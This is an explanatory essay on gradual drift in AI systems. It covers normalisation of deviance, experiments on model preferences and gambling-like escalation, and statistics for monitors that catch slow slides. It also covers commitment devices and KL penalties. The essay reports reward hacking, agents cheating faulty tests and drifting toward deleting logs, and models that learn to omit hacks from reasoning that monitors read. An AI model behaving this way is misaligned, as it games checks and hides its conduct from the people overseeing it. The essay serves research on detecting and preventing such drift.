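The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a much slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break apart 73 seconds after launch and killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. Engineers found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but after studying it they concluded that the ring had a good safety margin and a second ring behind it, and judged the risk acceptable. On later flights, gas got past the first ring and eventually eroded the second. Each time, the engineers found an explanation and came to expect the new damage, and the flights continued.

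Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, where deviance meant departing from what the design predicted. The people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and reported the damage to their superiors, so her case fits a slide better than the case of the coding agents, who broke an explicit rule. The normalisation at NASA also took years of analysis and formal reviews, whereas Ozer and colleagues' agents cited a team norm after one message.

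Each safe return was weak evidence that the damage was tolerable, though it seemed to confirm it. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of 24 safe flights in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, argued that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong, and surviving it once did not make it safe. He was judging the rings against their original design, while the engineers had come to judge them against the last few flights.

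Vaughan's critics think she makes the decision look too innocent. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. On his reading, the engineers still saw the danger, and managers under pressure to launch overrode them. Reasoning from a disaster can also mislead, because organisations accept anomalies all the time and the ones that turn out to be harmless rarely get written about.

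The two accounts may describe different stages. Vaughan's explains how the shuttle came to be flying with damaged seals, while Perrow's better fits the night before the launch. OpenAI's launch has elements of both. The company had no test for sycophancy, so most reviewers saw no sign of it. A few testers did notice something off, but the people who decided to launch gave more weight to users' ratings.

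## Do language models seek comfort when given the choice?

Vaid's coding agents cheated to get past a faulty test, so we can learn little from their choices about what a model would pick if it had no test to pass. Other researchers have let language models choose between pictures, topics or bets, or between staying in a conversation and leaving it. A preference for comfort in these experiments would amount to a slide toward reward capture only if it also grew, or led to worse choices, as the model acted on it.

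### Turning choices into a score

The broadest study is *AI Wellbeing* (2026), in which Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tested 56 models. They measured "functional wellbeing", the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the method. The researchers showed a model two conversations, labelled as if the model had been the assistant in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". The model had to answer A or B. From many such answers, the researchers estimated an average value μ for each experience and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency in the answers. In the standard form of this method, the probability that the model picks A is

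$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The researchers also located a zero point, so a negative score means a bad experience and not just a less good one. These are some of the scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Conversation | Score |
| --- | --- |
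| User shares good personal news | +2.30 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User tries to make the model break its rules | −1.63 |

If the first two experiences both had a spread of 1, the model would pick the good news over the coding about 87% of the time.

The researchers also gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that the score needn't be the cause, because a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both leave those conversations and report that they made it sad.

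If Gemini acted on its scores, it would be quicker to leave a person in crisis than one planning a fraud, so comfort would conflict most with the task when the user most needed help.

### Static that scores higher than a cure for cancer

The researchers then searched for the inputs with the highest possible scores, called euphorics. For text, they used reinforcement learning to find passages that a model would choose over almost anything else in a hypothetical comparison. One passage, made for Qwen 2.5 72B, lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, freshly baked bread and a loved one's hand.

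For images, the researchers began with random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps to make the model more likely to choose the picture. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that an image made for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B started with a score of around −2, passed the score of the best natural image at about step 75 and levelled off near +4.5. The image still looks like static to a person, but models describe such images as kittens, baby pandas or a Buddha in a garden. When the researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

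The score climbed gradually, but only because the researchers kept changing the picture. To see whether a model would come back to such pictures by itself, they gave it four options with nothing to tell them apart. Each option led to a different pool of images:

- euphoric images;
- natural images that the model liked;
- natural images that it disliked;
- dysphoric images, which the researchers had optimised for the lowest possible score.

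In the first four rounds, the model had to try each option. After that it chose freely, and each choice showed it an image from the matching pool. A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25% of the time. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%.

These models clearly favoured the euphoric images, but the overall share of euphoric choices can't show whether the attraction grew. A model whose share rose steadily from 25% to 97% would average 61%, the same as a model that chose the euphoric option 61% of the time throughout. Some rise is likely anyway, because the model has to learn which option leads to which images. A better test would be to tell the model what each option contains, then check whether it would give up more for a euphoric image after a hundred exposures than after one.

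The models also had no task to neglect while looking at the images, and looking at them didn't noticeably lower their scores on standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more exposure to the images.

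Williams objects that the study tested whether models leave bad experiences but not whether they seek more of the good ones. The four-option test seems to answer part of that objection, at least for images built to attract a particular model.

### Four rooms and a purse of coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, used more ordinary rewards. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each. When Claude Opus 4 was asked what it would most like to discuss, "consciousness" was the most frequent keyword, with 74 mentions. When it was told to talk about anything it liked, the word dropped out of the top ten and liminal spaces, such as empty corridors, took its place as the main topic. A stated preference can therefore depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

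Tagliabue and Dung then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room covered the topics the model had named most often, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks and one had criticism and belittling remarks. The model toured all four rooms before choosing where to go. In some sessions it could explore freely. In others, the researchers introduced a cost or a reward for entering each room once the model had read four letters:

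| Room | Coins to enter | Coins earned by entering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite topics | 20 | 2 |
| Coding problems | 10 | 10 |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Criticism | 2 | 20 |

A model that had to pay to enter a room started with 200 coins, enough to visit the room with its favourite topics ten times or the room full of criticism a hundred times. A model that earned coins by entering a room started with none, and earned ten times as much in the room full of criticism.

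Over 90 sessions, the models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their behaviour, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. Tagliabue and Dung filled the favourite room with topics the models had already named, so the preferences were there from the start. Sessions lasted no more than 20 minutes, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether reading about a favourite topic makes a model want more of it.

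Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare. In a second experiment, they gave models a wellbeing questionnaire and changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. The models' answers generally changed.

### The freedom to bet again

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tests escalation more directly. Six fairly small models from 2024 or 2025 started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. The model could stop at any time.

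Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when bets were fixed, compared with 5% to 72% when models chose their own bets. Part of the reason is that a player can lose everything on a single $100 bet but not on a $10 one. Lee and colleagues therefore compared models that had to bet a set maximum every round with models that could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the freedom to bet less still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points.

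They then gave Llama-3.1-8B one freedom at a time:

| What the model could choose | Games ending in bankruptcy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, as every bet was $70 | 2% |
| One bet size for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% |
| A new bet size every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| A new bet size every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Almost all the difference came from being able to change the bet after seeing the result. With a fixed bet, the model usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could change the bet, it played about 16 rounds. In a repeat of the comparison, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games, so part of the gap comes from games in which it never bet.

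Setting their own goals also made the models take more risks. In a second game, they chose between a safe exit and three gambles that each lost money on average. When the prompt asked them to set their own profit goal, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward instead had no such effect.

Unlike the preference for favourite topics, some of this behaviour grew during play. When the models could choose their bets, the share of their balance they staked rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. With fixed bets it rose by 10%, because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance. But Lee and colleagues counted every decrease in this share as zero, which exaggerates the trend. A model that randomly staked either 5% or 10% of its balance would show an average rise of 25% without escalating.

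The models' goals are better evidence, because a target doesn't work as a stopping point if the player raises it as he approaches it. With the goal-setting prompt, the models raised their target during nearly half of the games, compared with 11% to 17% without it.

GPT-4o-mini's play most resembled a gradual slide. When it could bet up to $70, it typically bet $15 to $20 a round for 17 to 20 rounds. Each bet lost $1.50 to $2 on average, which added up to about $25 to $40 over a game. Still, a reviewer who knew the odds would have objected to the first bet. The early bets were easier to defend when the prompt left out the odds.

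### Two copies with nothing to do

The clearest gradual drift appeared when models had no task or prize. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model. The researchers told them little more than that they could do as they liked. In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then started thanking each other profusely and moved on to spiritual and poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or stretches of blank space.

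Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It didn't train the model to talk this way on purpose. A slight tendency to answer warmth with a little more warmth could be enough to produce it, because each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. A human user would usually interrupt this exchange by asking for something.

Each of these replies would seem harmless to a reviewer who read it right after the previous message, and neither copy had to decide to end up there. In most of these conversations the drift did no damage, because the copies had nothing else to do. The system card also reports that in automated tests where models did have a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, they entered the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time, which means they had drifted away from what they were supposed to be doing.

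When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed philosophy and thanked each other, but had rarely reached the spiritual stage. The later turns may therefore result more from two very polite speakers being unable to leave than from where the models would choose to take the conversation.

In August 2025, Anthropic also let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations with real users in its consumer chat app. The model can do this if the user remains abusive after several attempts to redirect the conversation, or if the user asks it to. Anthropic told it not to do this when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. The user can open a new chat immediately, so they lose little when the model ends one.

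Ending an abusive conversation is a comfort choice that Anthropic has already approved. The company had seen the model end harmful conversations in simulations before release, so the behaviour didn't develop through use. It could become a first step towards reward capture if "abusive" came to include users who were merely rude, and later users whose requests were tedious.

### Preference or performance

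All these choices might simply be a result of training. Language models learn from text about what people enjoy, and developers then train them to sound pleased when a user thanks them and to refuse harmful requests. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the models may be playing a character, representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. For example, a model playing a slot machine may chase its losses because it was trained on many stories about gamblers who do.

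Lee and colleagues partly tested for imitation by showing models a sample game in which the player raised his bets. The sample game increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This is evidence against copying from the prompt, but the models could still have picked up habits from the millions of pages they were trained on.

Ren replies that models show some traits that, as far as he knows, no lab trains into them, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. But people often write about that preference, so a model could easily have picked it up from their writing.

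A stronger reply is that separate measures of wellbeing agree. Euphorics optimised only on A-or-B choices also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. The measures agree more closely in larger models. This agreement makes random answers unlikely, but a larger model might also be better at playing a consistent character.

Experiments that change a model's internal activity can test whether a preference causes its choices. Williams describes one by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction of activity in Gemma-3-27B that tracked how much the model favoured a task. Strengthening it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise avoid. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and strengthening the equivalent direction in a larger Qwen model had no effect.

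It may not matter for predicting behaviour whether the preference belongs to the model or to a character it plays. A model playing someone who leaves unpleasant conversations will still leave them. The distinction matters more for predicting whether the behaviour will last, because a new prompt can change the character.

The euphorics are also very artificial. An image made for one model has little or no effect on another, and no ordinary user would produce one by accident. In some settings, models chose a euphoric passage over saving a human life, but the Center for AI Safety itself calls those settings "contrived." Its researchers wanted to find the limits of what models prefer, so the images show how far someone could push a model's choices on purpose, and are much weaker evidence that a model would drift that far in normal use.

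Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for patterns of choice, such as chasing losses, and make no claim about craving or suffering. The Center for AI Safety likewise doesn't claim that today's models are conscious. *Position* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls AI welfare "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) replies that researchers can study these states without settling whether a model is conscious, and proposes three tests for when they are justified in attributing such a state to a model. It also argues that the states matter for safety, because a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, and that sense predicts how safely the model acts.

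Escalation in these experiments also differs from escalation in rats, whose brains carry the effects of cocaine from one day to the next. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes in a model's weights from states that depend on the text in front of it and disappear when a new conversation starts. The learned preference for the euphoric option, the rising bets and the spiritual drift all seem to be of the second kind. They could last longer if developers trained a model on those conversations, or if the model kept notes and read them at the start of each session. For example, a gambling agent that wrote down its raised profit target would start the next game with that target.

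## Which monitoring would notice a slow slide?

A gambling agent that keeps its profit target in its notes could raise the target by 5% after every game. After twenty games, a $100 target would have grown to $265, though each increase would look small. Whether a monitor notices depends on what it measures and what it compares each measurement with.

### Why a closer look at each step doesn't help

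By definition, every step of a slide passes a fair review, so a more careful reviewer who still sees only one step won't stop it. A slide is much easier to detect by comparing measurements taken far apart in time. Suppose the share of tests that a coding agent skips varies by chance from week to week, and also rises by a tenth of a standard deviation a week (the standard deviation is the typical size of the chance variation). To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from one week to the next, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a monitor would need about 1,200 independent measurements from each week. If the two weeks were 30 weeks apart, two measurements from each would be enough.

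He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, found a similar weakness with agents that used only ordinary system tools but drifted from the user's request, for instance towards deleting logs. They tried nine ways of scoring single steps, each with three language models as judges. The best combination rated a drifting step as more suspicious than a harmless one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they scored whole runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, goal and evidence, drifting runs ranked as more suspicious than harmless ones at least 97% of the time.

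He et al. then built a monitor that follows a run as it happens. It first lists what the task requires, then adds up the agent's departures from the task, so several small ones can together trigger an alarm. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of drifting runs it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. With the two larger of three judging models, the F1 score was above 93% in every type of task, and at least 95.8% of harmless runs raised no alarm.

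The monitor did much worse, with a median F1 of 18%, when the agent only appeared to be working on the task, for example by rechecking evidence after it had finished. These runs were harder to catch in financial and clinical tasks, where the agent's own account is often the only evidence of whether the work is complete. He and colleagues constructed the drifting runs themselves, and the average run in their collection had only eight steps, so these results are weak evidence about drift over weeks or months.

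### One drift, three comparisons

To compare detectors, we can ignore chance variation in the agent's behaviour. Let z be how far that behaviour has drifted from its starting point, in standard deviations. Each week, z grows by 0.1.

A monitor with a moving baseline might compare each week with the mean of the previous ten weeks. Those weeks are 5.5 weeks back on average, so if the agent slides by 0.1 per week, the difference is always 0.55. If the alarm limit is 3, this monitor never fires, however far the agent slides. A monitor with a fixed baseline compares each week with the starting point, and the difference reaches 3 in week 30.

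A cumulative sum also uses the fixed baseline, but it adds up small excesses instead of waiting for a big one. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Each week the monitor updates a running total S:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + z - 0.5)$$

It raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps ordinary chance variation from piling up, and the floor of zero stops an agent from earning credit in good weeks that it could use up later. In the example, the total stays at zero through week 5, then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and passes 5 in week 15:

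| Week | Difference from the last ten weeks | Distance from the start | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |
| 20 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 3.0 (alarm) | 32.5 |

Real measurements are noisy, so every monitor sometimes gives a false alarm. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from week to week, the fixed limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 740 weeks and the cumulative sum about once in 940. The cumulative sum is therefore faster here without causing more false alarms. Lowering its alarm level from 5 to 3 would catch the drift even sooner, in week 13, but would cause a false alarm about every 120 weeks.

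False alarms also become more frequent as a company tracks more behaviours. With a hundred unrelated behaviours and an alarm level of 5, it would get a false alarm roughly every nine weeks.

A poor baseline does more damage. When the baseline is estimated from only four weeks of data, there is about a one in six chance that the agent's true starting average was at least half a standard deviation above the estimate. If it was half a standard deviation above, the 0.5 that the monitor subtracts each week only offsets the error, and false alarms come about every 38 weeks.

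Fixed baselines also go out of date. A new tool or kind of task can change an agent's behaviour for good reasons, and someone then has to reset the baseline. If the drift in the example continued and someone reset the baseline every ten weeks, z would never rise above 1 and the cumulative sum would never rise above 1.5. Because each reset might be easy to defend, the baseline could gradually shift along with the agent's behaviour.

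The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in 1995 as the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and treated those as normal. The profession could therefore forget how many fish there had once been without any scientist changing their own baseline.

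### How detectors did in tests

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) looked for the slowest drift that a monitor can detect. Hong trained simulated robots to move around and a separate model to predict each robot's next sensor readings. From step 300 of each 1,000-step run, Hong added a growing error to the readings related to speed, while monitors checked for unusually large prediction errors.

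The monitors caught nearly every case when the drift was above a certain rate, but almost none when it was not far below that rate. The threshold depended on the robot and on the monitor's settings, which could move it by roughly a factor of ten. A monitor that looks very reliable in tests with fast drift can therefore be useless against slower drift.

The monitors also missed every error that swung back and forth instead of growing. Hong argues that the upward and downward swings cancel out, but this explanation seems incomplete because the monitors used squared prediction errors, which can't cancel. The size of the errors may also have mattered, because at the same setting a growing error ended up 700 times as large as the peak of a swinging one.

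One robot, which hops on a single leg, often fell before any monitor raised an alarm. At one intermediate rate of drift, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the monitors needed about 50 steps of data. This robot was unstable even with almost no drift, falling in about half of its runs.

Cumulative sums did badly in this study, raising false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that vary over time even when the sensors work, which leaves the sum without a steady baseline. All these results come from robots with faulty sensors, so they are more informative about detectors than about slow changes in an agent's aims or habits.

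In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested detectors on language models. Three models kept track of something like warehouse stock over 100-turn conversations, and each turn ended with a question that had one correct answer. Models working from the full conversation fell from about 60% accuracy in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth, even when the questions got no harder.

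Şenol had planned to set the detectors' alarm levels using a baseline of conversations of constant difficulty, where accuracy should have been stable, but accuracy collapsed there too. As a result, for most versions of the detectors, no alarm level on accuracy could keep false alarms down to 5%.

Şenol also ran conversations in which the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the earlier turns. This removed the early collapse, so the main remaining declines were those Şenol deliberately caused by making the questions harder. Even then, a cumulative sum on accuracy detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns of the change.

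Part of the problem was that this detector started too late. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and skipped the first 20 averages, so it couldn't fire before turn 40, although some planned changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a cumulative sum that used turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. It caught 13 to 15 of the 18 drifting conversations, depending on the model, but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable conversations with Llama.

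A single conversation also contains too little information to reveal a modest decline. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a simple threshold can detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is

$$\delta \ge \frac{1.64\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

Here W is the number of turns in the average, m is the number of conversations the monitor pools, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's score before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six, and 5 with eighteen. A company that runs many copies of a model could therefore detect a slow decline that no single conversation would reveal. But pooling can hide a slide that affects only one copy.

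### Comparing early and late checkpoints

Monitoring is easier during training because engineers save the model's outputs and can go back to them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used these records to find when reward hacking began. In rubric-based training, one language model grades another's answers against a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues gave the grader a known weakness by adding a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a certain feature, such as praise for the answer itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could tell when the model started to exploit the bonus. It did so in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478.

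Features that already tended to appear in good answers generally took hold earlier. A reviewer would have had the least reason to object to them, because at first they appeared alongside good work.

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the finished training logs, without the clean scores or any hint about the weakness. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed a guess about the shortcut, counted how often it appeared at different steps, and narrowed down when it took hold. It found hacking in all six runs. Four of its estimates fell within the researchers' range for the onset, and the other two were early by five and six steps.

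Its errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, measured against the researchers' best single estimates. Of these, 82 came from one run in which the shortcut spread so gradually that the researchers' range was 142 steps wide. Monitors that judged 16 sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

Checking only the start and end of training isn't enough to show when a slide began. In a trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, when the shortcut was already obvious, instead of step 116, when it began.

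The method has been tried only on finished logs, so it hasn't been shown to stop a run in progress. Because every run in the test contained hacking, we also don't know how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without it. The agent started without knowing the shortcut, which is an advantage over Deng and colleagues' simulator, since the simulator has to learn from earlier runs with similar loopholes.

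### What to measure

A monitor with a good baseline will still miss a slide if what it measures stays the same. In Şenol's full-history conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has settled on the wrong stock count can reason from it quite consistently, so a monitor that tracked consistency would have missed the decline.

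Monitoring is safer when it measures an outcome that the agent can't influence. In the invented example of the payments library, the review score is no use because the agent fills in the checklist behind it. But someone else could run the full test suite after every twentieth change. The slow currency test would then take an average of a minute and a half per change, and any fault it can detect would be found within twenty changes.

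The gap between the reward and that outcome can give an earlier warning than the outcome alone. Wang and colleagues define the gap at training step t as

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\left(\text{reward}_i - \text{clean score}_i\right)$$

where N_t is the number of answers at that step. They date the onset of hacking to the point where both this gap and the shortcut's share of the top-scoring answers pass set levels.

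The gap between measured and true reward can grow while the true reward is still rising. In the earlier table of true reward against distance d, the true reward rises until d = 5. If the measured reward rises by 1 for each unit of d, the gap is already 0.4 at d = 2 and 1.6 at d = 4.

An independent measure can reveal a slow slide only if it doesn't share the reward's weakness. One of Wang and colleagues' models, which had learned to praise its own answers, scored 23.7 on a test of following precise instructions, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. A company that relied on Arena-Hard alone might have concluded that the self-praise was an improvement.

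Some outcomes are also much harder to measure than a failed test. For a companion chatbot, the outcome that matters is whether people are better off after months of use. That is slow to measure and depends on many other things in their lives.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can look there for signs of a shortcut. This works less well if training has taught the model not to mention shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

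During that run, hacking-related language became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests training on the reasoning caused the drop.

A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. Even a perfect count of the hacks that the model mentioned could have been misleading. Of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 left out. The number of mentioned hacks would fall by about 10% while the total rose.

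Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not prevent this. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in simple test settings, penalising a model for mentioning a certain form of cheating in its answer also led it to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

The reasoning in Google's run still revealed nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, so it remains worth reading. But a fall in the number of confessions is poor evidence that a model has improved, unless a check on its actual work shows the same fall. Because each signal has different blind spots, a monitor that combines several is more likely to notice a slide:

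| Signal | What it would catch | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step on its own | An openly broken rule | Harm that lies only in the sum of the steps |
| Change from recent weeks | A sudden jump or collapse | Steady drift, however far it goes |
| Distance from a fixed baseline | A large total change | Slow drift in its early stages |
| Cumulative sum from a fixed baseline | A small change that persists | A decline that began before the baseline, or a collapse too fast for the sum to build up |
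| Pooled results from many copies | A modest decline that most copies share | A slide in a single copy |
| Early and late checkpoints | A habit that spread during training | Shortcuts that leave no trace in the logs |
| The whole run against the user's request | A task that has gradually widened | Busywork where nobody can see whether the task is complete |
| Gap between reward and an independent outcome | A rising score without better work | Harm that the outcome doesn't measure, or a flaw that both measures share |
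| Written reasoning | Shortcuts that the model mentions | Shortcuts that it has learned not to mention |
| Changed beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 test | Reward-seeking | Bad habits that don't depend on those beliefs |

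## What stops a slide when each step looks acceptable?

After an alarm about a slow slide, someone still has to stop it, and the next step will look as reasonable as the last. The remedies with some chance of working limit how far the agent can drift in total, change what it gains from each step, or undo steps it has already taken. None of these depends on judging whether the next step is acceptable.

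### A line drawn in advance

The pill-taking Gandhi would do well to take five pills, if he could trust himself to stop there. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear in advance to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. Alexander calls a limit set this way a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a point that people settle on because it stands out.

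A fence works by changing what a person compares. In Alexander's other example, he is playing a computer game and plans to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and they still do at 12:10 and 12:20. If he has committed himself to midnight, he instead compares stopping then with giving up the only limit he was likely to keep, which probably means playing all night.

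Any limit on a slide will be arbitrary, because a slide has no natural stopping point. Midnight is no different from 12:01, and the Gandhi who has taken five pills would willingly swear a new oath to stop at ten. But the exact position of the limit often matters little. In the example of the payments library, each change that skips the slow test carries a 2% risk of letting a fault through. If a rule forces a full test after eight such changes, the chance that a fault has got in by then is 15%. If the rule allows twelve, it is 22%. Either limit is far better than making a hundred changes without a full test, which raises the chance to 87%.

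Whether a line holds matters more than where it is. Alexander thinks obvious boundaries are easier to keep, so a player who meant to stop at midnight and didn't may do better to stop at the end of the turn than at 12:10. Outside enforcement also helps, because the later Gandhi may not care about his oath but probably still cares about losing his possessions. But moving a line doesn't always start a slide. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and Alexander suggests that this exception to free speech has become a new line that people defend.

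Fences have drawbacks. A strict rule would force the agent to run a forty-minute test even after only correcting a comment. A fence can also restrain behaviour without preventing a change in what the agent wants, since Gandhi may keep his oath while wanting very much to break it.

Economists call such limits commitment devices and have tested them on people. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the effect persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the effect came entirely from the people who signed up, the account raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

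People can also choose limits that are too weak. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied savers who set their own penalty for missing deposits. The offer raised savings on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. The phone users described earlier were much keener on limits than the smokers were, and their limits reduced their phone use.

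All these people already wanted to change. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the next step has no reason to sign up, so the limit has to be in place before the slide begins.

### A budget for total change

Trainers of language models can limit total change without saying which behaviour they are worried about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to choose the policy π that maximises

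$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here 𝔼[r] is the average reward, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from it. Because the reference stays fixed, a hundred small moves lead to the same penalty as one large move to the same place. The penalty sets no hard limit, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a large change.

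The reference is usually the model from before reinforcement learning, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it can also be a checkpoint from the training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as training goes on, the penalty can come to dominate the reward, and the model almost stops changing. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model lets learning continue, but the penalty then no longer counts any of the earlier drift.

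Suppose the time an agent spends checking its work follows a bell curve. If training shifts the curve by m standard deviations without changing its shape, the KL divergence between the old and new curves is m²/2. A limit of 0.02 per round then allows a shift of 0.2 standard deviations per round, since 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

If trainers reset the reference after every round, twenty rounds can shift the curve by 4 standard deviations. The divergence from the start is then 4²/2 = 8, although the divergences measured in each round add up to only 0.4. The totals differ because divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift twenty times as large has 400 times the divergence. A checking time that is now average would have had roughly a one in 30,000 chance of occurring at the start. A limit of 0.4 measured from the original model would have allowed a shift of only about 0.9 standard deviations.

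The same thing happens when the limit is a price. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the known result that the best policy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

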